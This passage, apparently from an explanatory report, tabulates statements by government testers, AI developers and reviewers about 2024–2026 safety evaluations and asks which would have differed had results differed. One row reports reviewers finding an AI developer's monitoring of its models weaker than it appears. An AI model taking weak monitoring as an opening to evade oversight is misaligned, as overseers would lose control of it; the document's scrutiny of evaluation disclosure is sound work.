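|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biology chapters, 2024 | Scores on public questions | The government body that ran the tests | All of it | They would very probably have shown different scores |
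| UK AISI on its own biology findings, 2024 | Findings exist but are private | The government body that ran the tests | All of it | It could have used the same sentence |
| UK AISI's pooled results, 2025 | What unnamed models could do | The government body that ran the tests | All of it | It would probably have shown different scores |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on the 2024 tests | The tests took place | The sellers | At least the initial findings | They could have used the same sentence |
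| OpenAI on British tests of its safeguards, 2025 | The safeguards became much stronger | The seller | Over a dozen reports from the testers | It might have left the tests out |
| SecureBio on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Scores, and a weakness since repaired | A private tester | Its own tests | It would probably have shown different scores |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on Anthropic, 2026 | Risk is low, but monitoring is weaker than it looks | Reviewers at a nonprofit | Anthropic's internal report | They would probably have said so, unless Anthropic used its veto |
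| British cyber agency on encryption, 2026 | A secret discovery is new and valid | A senior government official | Classified information from the US | He would probably not have called it valid |

The answers in the last column are judgements, and some could be wrong. For example, US AISI might have dropped its biology chapter if a model had done alarmingly well. But it published the result in which the upgraded Sonnet beat the experts at handling DNA, which is some evidence that it would have published an unwelcome score.

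Readers learn nothing about test results from a statement that would have been the same whatever the tests had found, even if its writer had good access to them. UK AISI ran the biology tests itself and knew the full results, while the three METR reviewers had only read a company's report. Readers still learn more about the undisclosed evidence from the reviewers, because they said which way it pointed.
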